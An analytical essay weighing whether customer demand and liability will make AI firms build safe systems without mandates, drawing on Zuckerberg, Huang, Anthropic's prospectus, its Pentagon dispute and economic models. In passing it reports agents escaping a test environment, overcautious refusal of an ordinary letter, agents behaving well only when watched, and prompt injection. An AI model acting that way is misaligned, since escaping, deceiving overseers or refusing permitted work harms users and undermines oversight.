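# Will markets supply AI safety without mandates?

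## The argument and the economics it depends on

The market-supply argument is the claim that customers' demand for reliable AI makes firms build it safely, so safety mandates only add costs. A mandate is a legal duty to take a safety measure, such as testing a model before release. Voluntary commitments, which a company can drop, are not mandates, and neither is liability, the duty to pay damages after a product has hurt someone. Reliability means how consistently a system does what its user asks.

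The same reasoning applies to other trades. A restaurant that makes its regulars ill will lose them, even if no health inspector ever visits. If AI is like that, a law requiring developers to test their models only makes them do what they would have done anyway, and the public gets nothing for the expense. But diners do not see the kitchen, and few of them think about the smoke that blows into the flats upstairs, so cities have inspectors and chimney rules even though restaurants are publicly reviewed.

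### What Zuckerberg and Huang said

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that hundreds of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and infiltrated a website. An agent is a program that takes actions on its own, such as browsing, buying or writing code. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called on AI developers to coordinate the pace of their work. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, disagreed three days later in a post on X.

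Zuckerberg (2026) gave two reasons for expecting each company to look after safety by itself. The first is that people will not want agents that are "misaligned with them" and ignore what they ask, so companies gain by making their models more aligned. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend, and by people Zuckerberg meant users. The second is that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, quoted his view that trust and alignment "are quickly becoming the most important capabilities" that set models apart. TechCentral.ie quoted his prediction that a lab that neglects alignment "will fall behind".

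Zuckerberg cited Meta's own conduct as evidence. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he said that Meta had held back Muse, its AI agent, for several months to make it safe and secure, and had not asked anyone else to wait. Muse came out in early September. The delay is better evidence than it may look, because Zuckerberg had written in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of 10 August, that developers copy each other's innovations within months, so that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". A company that believes this and still waits several months must have expected to lose more by releasing an unready product. However, the account is Zuckerberg's own, and he did not say what Meta found or fixed. Muse is also a personal agent, to which people entrust their messages and shopping, so its faults harm Meta's customers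 first. Customer demand should be most effective at preventing this kind of fault, so the delay is weak evidence of how Meta would treat a fault that harmed only people who don't use its products.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, spoke the same day at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. Stanciuc (2026) reported the session in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, and Salesforce has put the full keynote on YouTube. "The market forces are already there," Huang said, as quoted in Ingham's (2026) *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*. He then rejected both new laws and new regulations, and called safety an engineering problem, not a legal one. In remarks printed in Spanish in Infobae's *No necesitamos nuevas leyes ni nuevas regulaciones* (2026),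 he argued that people can control AI because it is hardware and software that they build, and that existing laws already apply to it.

Huang advised companies to run as fast as they can, pause if they feel they are losing control, and release nothing they do not trust. According to ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026), he called the choice between speed and safety a false one. A Russian report, *Нам не нужны новые законы* (2026), adds that he said companies already have the test environments, methods and market incentives. It also reports that he later told CNBC that "we have plenty of laws" and that rival labs need no antitrust exemption to discuss safety. His rule leaves the decision to the developer, who knows the product best, but it assumes that a developer with doubts will have enough reason to act on them.

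Zuckerberg and Huang made somewhat different claims. Zuckerberg was answering a proposal that companies slow down together, and his post said nothing against legislation. In his August essay, he calls government policy "necessary" and asks for export controls on chips, government access to models before they finish training, and tighter control of dangerous biological materials. Huang wanted no new laws. The full market-supply argument combines Zuckerberg's reasons with Huang's conclusion, but someone can accept the reasons without the conclusion.

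### Earlier versions

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that AI companies should be free to build as fast as they can, and that existing law covers most of the crimes people might commit with AI. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published the same year, he praised the discipline of markets, in which sellers who fail to attract buyers either learn or close. The economist Robin Hanson made a more exact argument in *AI Risk, Again* (2023). He described a likely future in which many firms supply many AIs, and competition and law together push those firms towards AIs that behave lawfully and give customers what they want. He granted that competition sometimes leads firms to cheat customers in ways they cannot see, or to hurt everybody a little, as polluters do, but he thought such cases were rare. Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics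 of AI, has argued that market forces will shape the values of AI systems, since developers train what customers will pay for.

Most of the disagreement now concerns Hanson's two exceptions. Determining whether they are rare in AI requires evidence as well as theory.

One of the argument's main premises, that safety enables adoption, came from people who worry about AI safety. For years they have told companies that nobody will hand serious work to a system they cannot trust. Anthropic has built a strategy on this premise called a "race to the top", in which the safest developer sets a standard that others must match to keep their customers. Its president, Daniela Amodei, has said that the market rewards safe AI. Zuckerberg similarly writes in his essay that developers must solve alignment before billions of people will adopt personal agents. Safety advocates conclude from this premise that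 companies should invest in safety and have little to fear from rules, while proponents of the market-supply argument conclude that companies will invest without any rules.

If safety is profitable, a company will buy some of it. But to show that a mandate would add nothing, one has to show that the company will buy as much as the public needs.

Zuckerberg comes closest to arguing for the larger claim in a passage on trust in his August essay. He reasons that people will adopt an agent only if they trust it with sensitive details, and that they will not trust one that puts a company's interests above theirs. If billions of people one day use and scrutinise such agents, he concludes, developers must by then have solved alignment to individuals' interests. He is inferring safety from popularity, which works only if people reliably avoid products that work against them. Meta's own history makes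 that hard to assume. In August the company agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of US state attorneys general that it had designed its platforms to be addictive to young users and had misled consumers about the risks. The settlement is not a finding of fault, but billions of people adopted those platforms, and neither side in the lawsuit treated their popularity as proof that they were harmless.

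### The premises, one by one

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Buyers want safety.
2. Buyers can detect it.
3. What protects buyers protects everyone else.
4. Rivals compete on it.
5. So a mandate adds only cost.

It is easy to accept that someone who gives an agent a bank card wants it to be safe. But buyers also want other things, and safety measures sometimes annoy them. In his essay, Zuckerberg complains that a leading model refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents because it judged standardised testing unethical. Most readers will side with the user, and competition will no doubt push developers to train such refusals away. The same pressure applies to refusals that protect someone, such as refusing to help a customer harass a neighbour, because developers risk losing that customer too.

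Users notice a botched hotel booking within the hour, but they have no way of telling whether a model would give an attacker useful instructions or whether an agent behaves well only while someone is watching. Independent evaluators could check for such faults on buyers' behalf. Zuckerberg calls hiring them industry best practice and would like to see more of them, but he stopped short of backing Anthropic's proposal to give them deeper access to the most advanced models, according to Xataka's *Jensen Huang, CEO de Nvidia*. Evaluators help the market only if they see enough to judge, they publish what they find, and buyers then choose differently.

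The argument depends most on its premise about everyone else, which consumer demand supports least. An agent that faithfully does what its user intends is aligned with that user, but if the user is a thief, this doesn't help the victim. Zuckerberg's reply relies on a different mechanism, which he calls the balance of power. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases he ought to lose, but if everyone had one, justice would improve. Similarly, one person with superhuman hacking skill could break into almost any system, but if everyone had that skill, defenders would find and close the security holes first.

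This argument is serious where attackers and defenders use the same tool and the defender can act in time, as may be true of software. Zuckerberg himself does not rely on it for biological weapons. He wants government to restrict physical materials and speed up the approval of cures, and he wants society to adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. These proposals are public policy, and he turns to them where customers' choices no longer protect anyone.

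Finally, competition has to reward careful firms more than quick ones. In September Zuckerberg wrote that labs which neglect alignment will fall behind, but in August he had written that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that does not let its system direct a substantial share of its computing power towards self-improvement "will inherently fall behind". He regards such self-improvement as a danger because it could produce a single system more powerful than everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and others commit to keeping the significant majority of their computing power for serving people, which would be unnecessary if competition were not pushing them the other way.

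### Four ideas from economics

The weak points in these premises are all familiar to economists, and the restaurant will serve to explain them.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, so the price leaves it out. Smoke that drifts from a restaurant into the flats upstairs is an example. Neither the diners nor the owner pays for it, and a rival with a better chimney cannot win customers by advertising the chimney, because the customers never breathed the smoke.

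A tail risk is a very unlikely event whose loss is large enough to matter in the average. Suppose a restaurant with an old gas line has one chance in 10,000 each year of an explosion that does $50 million of damage. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, enough to justify a repair costing less than that. Yet almost every such restaurant will go decades without an explosion, and its regulars will learn nothing about the gas line from eating there. Buyers in a market learn from experience, so they learn little about rare events.

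A person or firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it could cause, so liability does not fully deter it. A firm can have enough money to pay ordinary claims and still be judgment-proof against its worst accident. If the restaurant's owner has $200,000, that is the most his victims can collect after the explosion. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion each year, his expected liability is $20 a year, while the true expected loss is $5,000.

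A published AI safety method is a public good, meaning that everyone can use it whether or not they paid for it, so private firms tend to underfund it. Likewise, if a restaurant owner finds a cheap way to keep oysters safe and publishes it, every restaurant in the country benefits but only he has paid. He may do it anyway, out of decency or for the publicity, but he will spend less on such work than it is worth to everyone combined.

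### How much safety a firm would choose

A short formula shows how these ideas fit together. The notation is home-made, and none of the people quoted above uses it. Let s be the level of safety a firm builds in. Let c(s) be what that safety costs, including delay and lost performance. B(s) is the expected harm that remains for buyers and T(s) the expected harm that remains for third parties, meaning everybody else. Society wants the level of s that minimises

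c(s) + B(s) + T(s).

A firm that looks only to its profit minimises

c(s) + a·B(s) + k·T(s).

Here a is the share of harm to buyers that the firm bears through lost sales, and k is the share of harm to others that it bears through liability or damage to its reputation. If a and k both equal 1, the level of safety that is best for the firm is also best for society, and a mandate can only interfere. a is lower when buyers cannot detect a fault, and k is lower when firms cannot pay the damages they owe or victims never learn what hurt them.

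The market-supply argument therefore needs *a* to be near 1, and either *T* to be small or *k* to be near 1. Strictly, the size of *T* matters less than how much it would still fall if the firm did more, because a firm's indifference to a harm it cannot reduce leaves no one worse off, even if the harm is large.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the sizes involved. Suppose that spending s million dollars on safety leaves buyers with an expected harm of 16/s million dollars, and third parties with an expected harm of either 9/s million (small) or 84/s million (large). All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

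| Case | Firm spends | Best for society | Total cost at the firm's choice | Lowest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small harm to others, a = 1, k = 0 | 4 | 5 | 10.25 | 10 |
| Large harm to others, a = 1, k = 0 | 4 | 10 | 29 | 20 |
| Large harm to others, a = 1, k = 0.25 | 6.1 | 10 | 22.5 | 20 |
| Large harm to others, a = 0.25, k = 0 | 2 | 10 | 52 | 20 |

When the harm to others is small, the market falls short of the best result by a quarter of a million, about 2.5 per cent, even without liability. When the harm is large, the firm still spends 4 million, because its customers' worries have not changed, and the total cost to society is almost 50 per cent higher than it needs to be. Making the firm liable for only a quarter of the harm to others removes most of that excess. The argument therefore depends heavily on Zuckerberg's second incentive, and the limits of liability matter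 as much to its critics.

The best case against mandates is that regulators do not know c, B and T either, so they will miss the ideal level. In this example, where harm to others is small, a rule helps only if it forces spending to between 4 million and 6.25 million, and anything stricter leaves society worse off than no rule. Where harm to others is large, any requirement between 4 million and 25 million is an improvement, before counting the cost of running the scheme. Someone can therefore reasonably oppose mandates without believing that markets are perfect, if they believe that T is small and regulators are clumsy. Much of the disagreement between Zuckerberg and Amodei is about the size of T. Ingham reports Amodei's warning that AI could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months, while Zuckerberg complains of rhetoric "filled with doom".

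The formula treats safety as a single quantity, but a firm can work hard on the faults its customers notice and neglect the rest. If the two kinds of work overlap, so that testing an agent for the user's sake also makes it safer for strangers, then demand from buyers lowers T at no extra cost, and the premise about everyone else holds. If they don't overlap, a firm can score very well with customers without lowering T. The share a can also rise above 1. Buyers sometimes abandon a brand after one widely reported accident, and a firm that fears this may spend more on safety than the harm alone would justify.

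Research is another gap, because none of c, B and T for one firm includes what its safety work is worth to its rivals and their customers, so the firm leaves that value out even when a and k both equal 1. Zuckerberg has remarked that developers absorb each other's innovations within months. This means a safety method will spread quickly, which is good for the public, but whoever pays for it cannot keep the advantage for long. A method that makes the product itself better can earn back its cost in those few months, but one that only protects third parties earns nothing.

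### The replies

Many of the first replies were about motive. Barmann (2026) wrote the next day, in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, that Zuckerberg wants nothing to hinder Meta in catching up with its competitors. Infobae pointed out that Nvidia's growth depends on continued sales of AI systems, which regulation might slow. Xataka pointed out that Huang has built his strategy on open models, which benefit from low barriers to adoption. These interests are fair reasons to check the two men's claims, but they do not make the claims false. The other camp has interests too. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, told *The Times* that Amodei's plan for labs to set safety standards jointly was "a cartel by any other name". If he is right, joint standards could shut out smaller competitors, a drawback the formula omits.

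Among other critics, Xataka and Infobae both recalled that in 2024 faulty software from CrowdStrike, a computer security company, crashed its customers' machines and stopped thousands of flights. CrowdStrike had a strong commercial reason to be reliable, but the passengers were not its customers, so the case illustrates an externality. Yet one failure cannot show that the firm's general level of care was too low, and it is not obvious which mandate would have prevented the failure. Marc Benioff, the Salesforce chief executive who interviewed Huang on stage, cited social media, which he said had hurt many companies. According to Stanciuc, Benioff later said that the labs can set their own pace and must answer for the results.

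Zuckerberg also had support, including from Silicon Valley figures close to the White House. In an interview with NBC News, he argued that companies already have "plenty of commercial incentive" to make their AI safe, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026), which carried a Reuters report of 26 September. He saw no need for "some kind of industrywide coordination". This is in tension with his August essay, in which he wrote that labs should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if a self-improving system shows signs of harmful behaviour. He also told NBC that developers should concentrate on understanding what users want and handling their information discreetly, rather than on catastrophic scenarios. In the formula's terms, he was talking about B and did not answer his critics, who were mostly talking about T.

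The most developed reply, *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026), appeared in the magazine *The Argument* in November. Yank-Jacobs first accuses Zuckerberg of having amplified political extremism and addicted teenagers with little apparent thought for the consequences, and of changing his principles to suit the political climate. His economic argument, which doesn't depend on these accusations, is that Anthropic's race to the top works only as long as rivals have to match its standards. If a major rival can gain ground by putting speed and scale ahead of safeguards, companies that try to maintain safety risk falling behind. Yank-Jacobs thinks Meta is now such a rival, citing the popularity of Muse and a newer model, Muse Wonder, which reviewers placed among the most capable in October. He also credits Zuckerberg with writing the safety statement that the heads of the labs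 signed at the White House in September, but calls it toothless.

In the formula, a fast rival raises c(s) for everyone else, because they now lose more customers with each month of testing. This happens whatever Zuckerberg's motives are, and his own remark about two-month leads implies it. But Yank-Jacobs has to explain the Muse delay. Zuckerberg, the supposed corner-cutter, waited for months and then, by his own account, had one of the first popular AI assistants. He may be right that users reward care. Or they may reward the care they can see, in an agent that reads their mail, and Meta might have waited less over a fault that would harm only strangers. Zuckerberg's NBC interview came six weeks before the essay in *The Argument*, so it does not address the charge.

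## Business customers who pay for safer AI

The argument that markets will supply safety should work best for business customers. People who download a free assistant rarely test it first, but a bank considering whether to give an agent access to its accounts has security staff and lawyers who can refuse, and it knows that a fault would cost it money. The share of harm to buyers that a developer bears through lost sales, a in the earlier formula, should be closer to 1 here than in any consumer market.

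Anthropic's Daniela Amodei argued that the market will reward safe AI in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which WIRED released in December 2025 as *Teaching AI to Think Responsibly*. WIRED's article on the interview, *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, reported that more than 300,000 startups, developers and companies were using some version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Amodei told Levy that "no one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" and that these customers want AI that can do great things and is also reliable and safe.

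### Anthropic's growth

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and most of it comes from businesses that pay by the amount of text the models process. The prospectus for its stock market listing, published on 26 October 2026, showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year and a net loss of $80.7 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Most of that loss, $72.4 billion, was an accounting charge on financial instruments that can convert into shares, and the operating loss was $693 million, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

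In the year to September, the number of Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. The company also reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, meaning that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, even after subtracting those who left. This is the best figure in the prospectus for Amodei's side, because these customers had a year to find out what Claude does with their data and code, and businesses that had suffered badly from it would hardly have increased their spending ninefold. In *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, Fortune's AI editor, Kahn, credited the company's safety stance with helping it win over big business.

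### What the customers are paying for

The figures show that customers like the product, but they are much weaker evidence of why. Daily Sabah attributes the steady stream of business customers to Anthropic's early decision to train its models for coding. A software company that chooses a model because it is the best at coding has not paid for safety, even if the model's developer is safety-minded. Measuring what safety is worth to buyers would require comparing the prices of two models that are equally capable but not equally safe, and one company's sales totals don't allow that comparison. Some of the growth also required heavy spending. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026) reports that spending on sales, marketing and partnerships rose from $120 million in the first half of 2025 to $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026.

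Anthropic has warned investors that its customers could spend less, switch to cheaper models or adopt open-source ones, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

Businesses would plainly pay for some safety properties, such as resistance to prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email so that an agent reading it obeys the attacker instead of its user. A company can test for this before it buys by planting such instructions itself and counting how often the agent follows them. It also bears much of the loss if an attack succeeds. The premises that buyers want safety and can detect it therefore both look sound here, and a developer can advertise better test results. But a business has less reason to test whether the same model would help a stranger make a weapon.

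Daniela Amodei's brother Dario has described safety as a commercial burden. He said on a podcast in February that Anthropic is under enormous commercial pressure and that "we make it even harder for ourselves" by doing more safety work than other companies (Fortune, 2026). In 2022, Anthropic held back a chatbot that was ready so it could do more safety testing, and about three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT and set off a boom, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Dario told TIME that he suspected the delay was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

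The siblings can both be right, because making Claude less likely to leak a client's files helps sell Claude, while spending months on a danger that no client has asked about only delays the product.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus in his newsletter on AI, found that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. A prospectus would be a natural place to tell investors that both kinds of safety are profitable. He also reports that Anthropic's core plan is to have its AI improve its own successors, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. The tone of the prospectus is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe, because Mowshowitz would like the company to be more cautious and because companies write prospectuses to reassure investors and avoid lawsuits. The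 plan is better evidence because it shows what Anthropic thinks it has to do to keep its customers.

### A buyer that wanted fewer limits

One very large customer, the US Defense Department, asked Anthropic to remove safeguards. According to Anthropic's court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

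Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases the rest of its account on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept the language, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" in the department's systems. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, though the rest of the federal government may still buy it.

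Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one of the resulting supply chain risk designations. She found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticising the government, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but said that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treats a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions"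 as a supply chain risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) looked at the court's record in earlier cases and concluded that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

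The department's officials would say that they wanted a more reliable product, not a less safe one. The majority accepted their fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered necessary and within the contract. A buyer who measures only reliability will count any refusal as a defect, whatever its purpose. The episode is therefore consistent with Daniela Amodei's sentence, but it shows that the sentence gives little reason to expect safety. The two restrictions protected Americans whom the government might watch and people whom a weapon might target. None of these people were party to the contract, and the department pressed Anthropic to give up their protection.

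Other customers do not seem to have left. More than 1,900 had paid Anthropic at least $1 million over the twelve months to September, nearly double the number in April, according to Asianet Newsable. This is a rough test because the designation came in March, before the April count. Mowshowitz notes that growth slowed in the third quarter, but he does not blame the dispute and expects growth to pick up again. It is unclear whether customers admired the refusal or most of them just wanted good code.

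Either way, the case gives some support to the view that markets will supply safety. Anthropic refused a powerful buyer and kept growing, so customers did not force it to abandon the people it was protecting. But a developer with a weaker product might not have been able to afford to refuse, and Hegseth's order covered AI contracts in general, which favors any rival willing to sell without such limits.

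### A model of companies that pay for accidents

Sales figures cannot show whether business demand produces enough safety, because nobody observes how much would be enough, but an economic model can show what the answer depends on. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) assumes that a single provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the chatbot does harm, for instance by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider bears no direct loss.

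The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training, then bargains with each agency over the fee for access. Each agency then decides how much safety data of its own to add. Finally, the agencies compete for customers by choosing how much to sell. Tsoy solves the game backwards, from the last step to the first, so that everyone anticipates the later steps.

Once an agency uses the AI, each booking costs it

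g + h / (x + n^ρ)^β.

The letters differ slightly from Tsoy's to avoid a clash with the earlier formula. The cost that safety work cannot remove is g, and h sets the size of the accident costs that safety work can reduce. The agency's own safety data is x and the provider's is n. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the provider's general data carries over to the agency's task. The exponent β sets how fast accidents decline as data grows. If β = 1, doubling the data halves the avoidable accident cost. This smooth decline follows scaling laws, the regular pattern in which AI models make fewer errors as their training data increases.

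The agency weighs those accident costs against the price of data, λ per unit. Let S be the amount its profit falls when its cost per booking rises by one unit. Its best total level of safety, counting the provider's contribution, is then

x + n^ρ = (βhS/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

With β = 1, this is the square root of hS/λ. If the provider supplies less than that, the agency buys the difference. Otherwise it buys nothing.

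### Why competing firms invest so much

The size of S explains why competition leads firms to invest heavily. Suppose five agencies each sell a million bookings a year. Tsoy measures how similar their services are with a number between 0 and 1, called substitutability. Here it is 0.8, so customers switch fairly readily. If one agency reduces its accident costs by a cent per booking, it saves $10,000 at its old sales, but its profit rises by about $14,100 because it sells more and its rivals sell less. The four rivals lose about $10,250 between them, so the industry gains only about $3,850. Travellers gain roughly $8,080 from lower prices.

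Five agencies that coordinated to maximise their joint profit would count only the $3,850, while a competing agency counts $14,100, 3.67 times as much. When β = 1, the safety level grows with the square root of the stake, so the competing agencies reach about 1.91 times the safety level that would maximise the industry's profit.

Tsoy also compares the agencies' choice with the one that would maximise market welfare, meaning firms' profits plus what consumers gain from buying the product. In this example, the industry and travellers together gain about $11,900. A competing agency ignores both what travellers gain and what its rivals lose. Because the rivals' losses are slightly larger, it invests about 1.09 times the level that would maximise market welfare.

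| Whose gains count | Gain from saving $10,000 | Resulting safety level |
|---|---|---|
| The whole industry | $3,850 | 100 |
| Industry and consumers' purchases (market welfare) | $11,900 | 176 |
| One competing agency | $14,100 | 191 |
| Market welfare plus direct harm to consumers equal to the agencies' avoidable accident costs | $21,900 | 239 |

The first three rows come close to proving the market-supply argument for this kind of fault. Even without a mandate, agencies that fear losing travellers to each other make their chatbots a little safer than market welfare requires.

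The result depends on how strongly the agencies compete. If substitutability is 0.5 instead of 0.8, the five agencies fall about 3 per cent short of the market-welfare level, and two agencies can never exceed it. But adding competitors also reduces each agency's sales, so each has less money at stake in its chatbot's safety.

The last row of the table uses an extension from Tsoy's appendix. Market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, such as a traveller's loss from following bad legal advice, except where the agency pays for it. If this uncounted harm is as large as the agencies' own avoidable accident costs, and safety data reduces both in the same way, the agencies fall about 20 per cent short of the best level. In this example the surplus disappears once the uncounted harm exceeds about 22 per cent of what accidents cost the agencies. Harm to strangers would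 have the same effect if it grew with the number of bookings, and agencies have even less reason to notice it.

### Why the provider invests too little

The provider's safety work benefits all five agencies at once, so it can save them more in total than it costs. But the provider earns money from this work only through the agencies' fees, which it negotiates after deciding how much to invest. If it has half the bargaining power, it recovers half of what the work saves the agencies.

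As an invented example, suppose each of the five agencies wants a total safety level of 50. Its own data costs $8,000 a unit, and the provider's costs $1,000 a unit. Let ρ = 0.5, so that n units from the provider are worth √n to every agency. If everyone coordinated, the provider would collect 400 units, worth 20 to each agency, and each agency would make up the remaining 30 with its own data. At that point, one more unit from the provider would cost $1,000 and save the agencies $1,000 in total, and any units after that would save less than they cost.

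A provider that recovers only half the saving stops at 100 units, a quarter of the coordinated amount. The benefit of each extra unit of data falls slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of n, so halving the reward cuts the best investment by a factor of four. The contribution to each agency drops from 20 to 10, and each agency has to buy 40 units of its own.

Chatbots are as safe as before because the agencies make up for the work the provider no longer does. But the agencies spend $400,000 more on data while the provider saves only $300,000, so the industry wastes $100,000. The agencies would have been willing to pay the provider jointly to do the work, but each one bargains separately and none wants to pay for a benefit that the others will share. This is a small-scale version of the public-good problem in the restaurant example.

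These figures assume subscription fees, where the agency pays a fixed sum on top of the cost of running the AI. If the agency instead pays a markup on each unit of text, which is how Anthropic earns most of its business revenue, the provider invests only about an eighth of the coordinated amount. The markup raises the cost of each booking, which hurts the agency more than the fee itself, so the provider can't charge as much for the same benefit.

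When the provider has many customers, it may do so much safety work that the agencies stop doing any. The agencies then no longer make up the provider's shortfall, and their chatbots are less safe than they should be. With the exponents, bargaining power and customer numbers used here, the provider would collect about 70 per cent of the data that maximises market welfare. More providers would not necessarily help. Tsoy finds that competition between providers lowers their fees but barely changes safety, whereas Zuckerberg expects labs that neglect alignment to fall behind.

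### What the model leaves out

Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risks, such as an AI that helps someone cause an epidemic. The results apply only to smaller errors that follow smooth scaling laws, such as bad legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot.

Tsoy also assumes that more safety data never makes the AI less useful, and that each firm has already accounted for any alignment tax (the performance, money or time lost to a safety measure) when it decides what behaviour it wants from the model. This is reasonable for most complaints about chatbots, since travellers and agencies both want correct advice. But the Defense Department complained about two of the safeguards themselves, which it regarded as faults, and more data about what it wanted would have led to their removal sooner.

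In the model, firms also have identical costs, and the AI does not give any of them enough of an advantage to drive the others out of business. These assumptions fit travel agencies better than they fit competing AI developers.

### Minimum standards

Tsoy then adds a regulator that can measure how often accidents will happen and impose fines large enough that every firm complies. A standard for the finished chatbots changes nothing if the agencies already exceed it, as the market-supply argument predicts. A higher standard makes the chatbots safer and does not lead the provider to do less safety work. It also costs the agencies money, and if it is strict enough, they may choose to do without the AI.

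Suppose the regulator in the example requires a safety level of 60, and the agencies have chosen 50. If accidents do no harm to travellers beyond what the agencies pay for, the rule is a mistake, because the best level is about 46. If the uncounted harm is as large as the agencies' avoidable accident costs, the best level is about 62, and the rule helps. The regulator therefore needs to know something about harm that does not appear in any firm's accounts.

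If the law instead required the provider to collect the full 400 units, the agencies would buy less data of their own, the industry would save the wasted $100,000, and the chatbots would be exactly as safe as before. Only a rule requiring more than 2,500 units would raise their safety above 50. A mandate can therefore be worthwhile even when it adds no safety, because it shifts data collection to whoever can do it most cheaply. But the provider would lose money, and a very strict rule could drive it out of the market.

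Fines for accidents raise investment in safety by increasing what a firm loses from each accident. Subsidies could have some of the same effect without reducing profits, but someone has to fund them. Tsoy also finds that merely dividing existing liability between the provider and the agencies does not affect safety, because the provider recovers its share through higher fees.

### When a weak rule makes things worse

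Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a standard that is too low could reduce safety, whereas in Tsoy's model it is harmless. They studied a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's AI for a particular use. The two first agree how to share the revenue, which rises in step with the safety of the finished product. Then the developer does some safety work, and the specialist adds more. Each one's cost grows with the square of the improvement it makes, so large improvements are disproportionately expensive.

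Suppose the developer and the specialist share revenue equally, and each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue. With no regulation, the developer raises safety from 0 to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each receives 0.25 and spends 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

Now the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly less than the market was already supplying. The developer realises that the specialist will have to reach 0.49 regardless, so it does no safety work. The specialist spends 0.240 to earn 0.245 and barely stays in business. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the law.

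A standard of 0.38 causes a larger loss, because the developer still prefers to do nothing and safety falls by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by continuing to invest, so the rule has no effect. The example assumes an equal split of revenue to keep the arithmetic simple, but Laufer and colleagues prove that some standard just below the market level will backfire however the two divide the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it.

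Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The cost assumptions matter a great deal. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated specialist adds a fixed improvement to whatever it receives, so a developer that stops working on safety ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A standard removes that penalty by forcing the specialist to make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, the agencies make up the difference even without a standard, because each aims for a fixed total, so a low standard gives the provider no new reason to do less. Both papers are theoretical, and neither tests which pattern real companies follow. A legislator who doesn't know which pattern applies should be wary of putting a weak rule on the companies that apply AI without regulating its developer.

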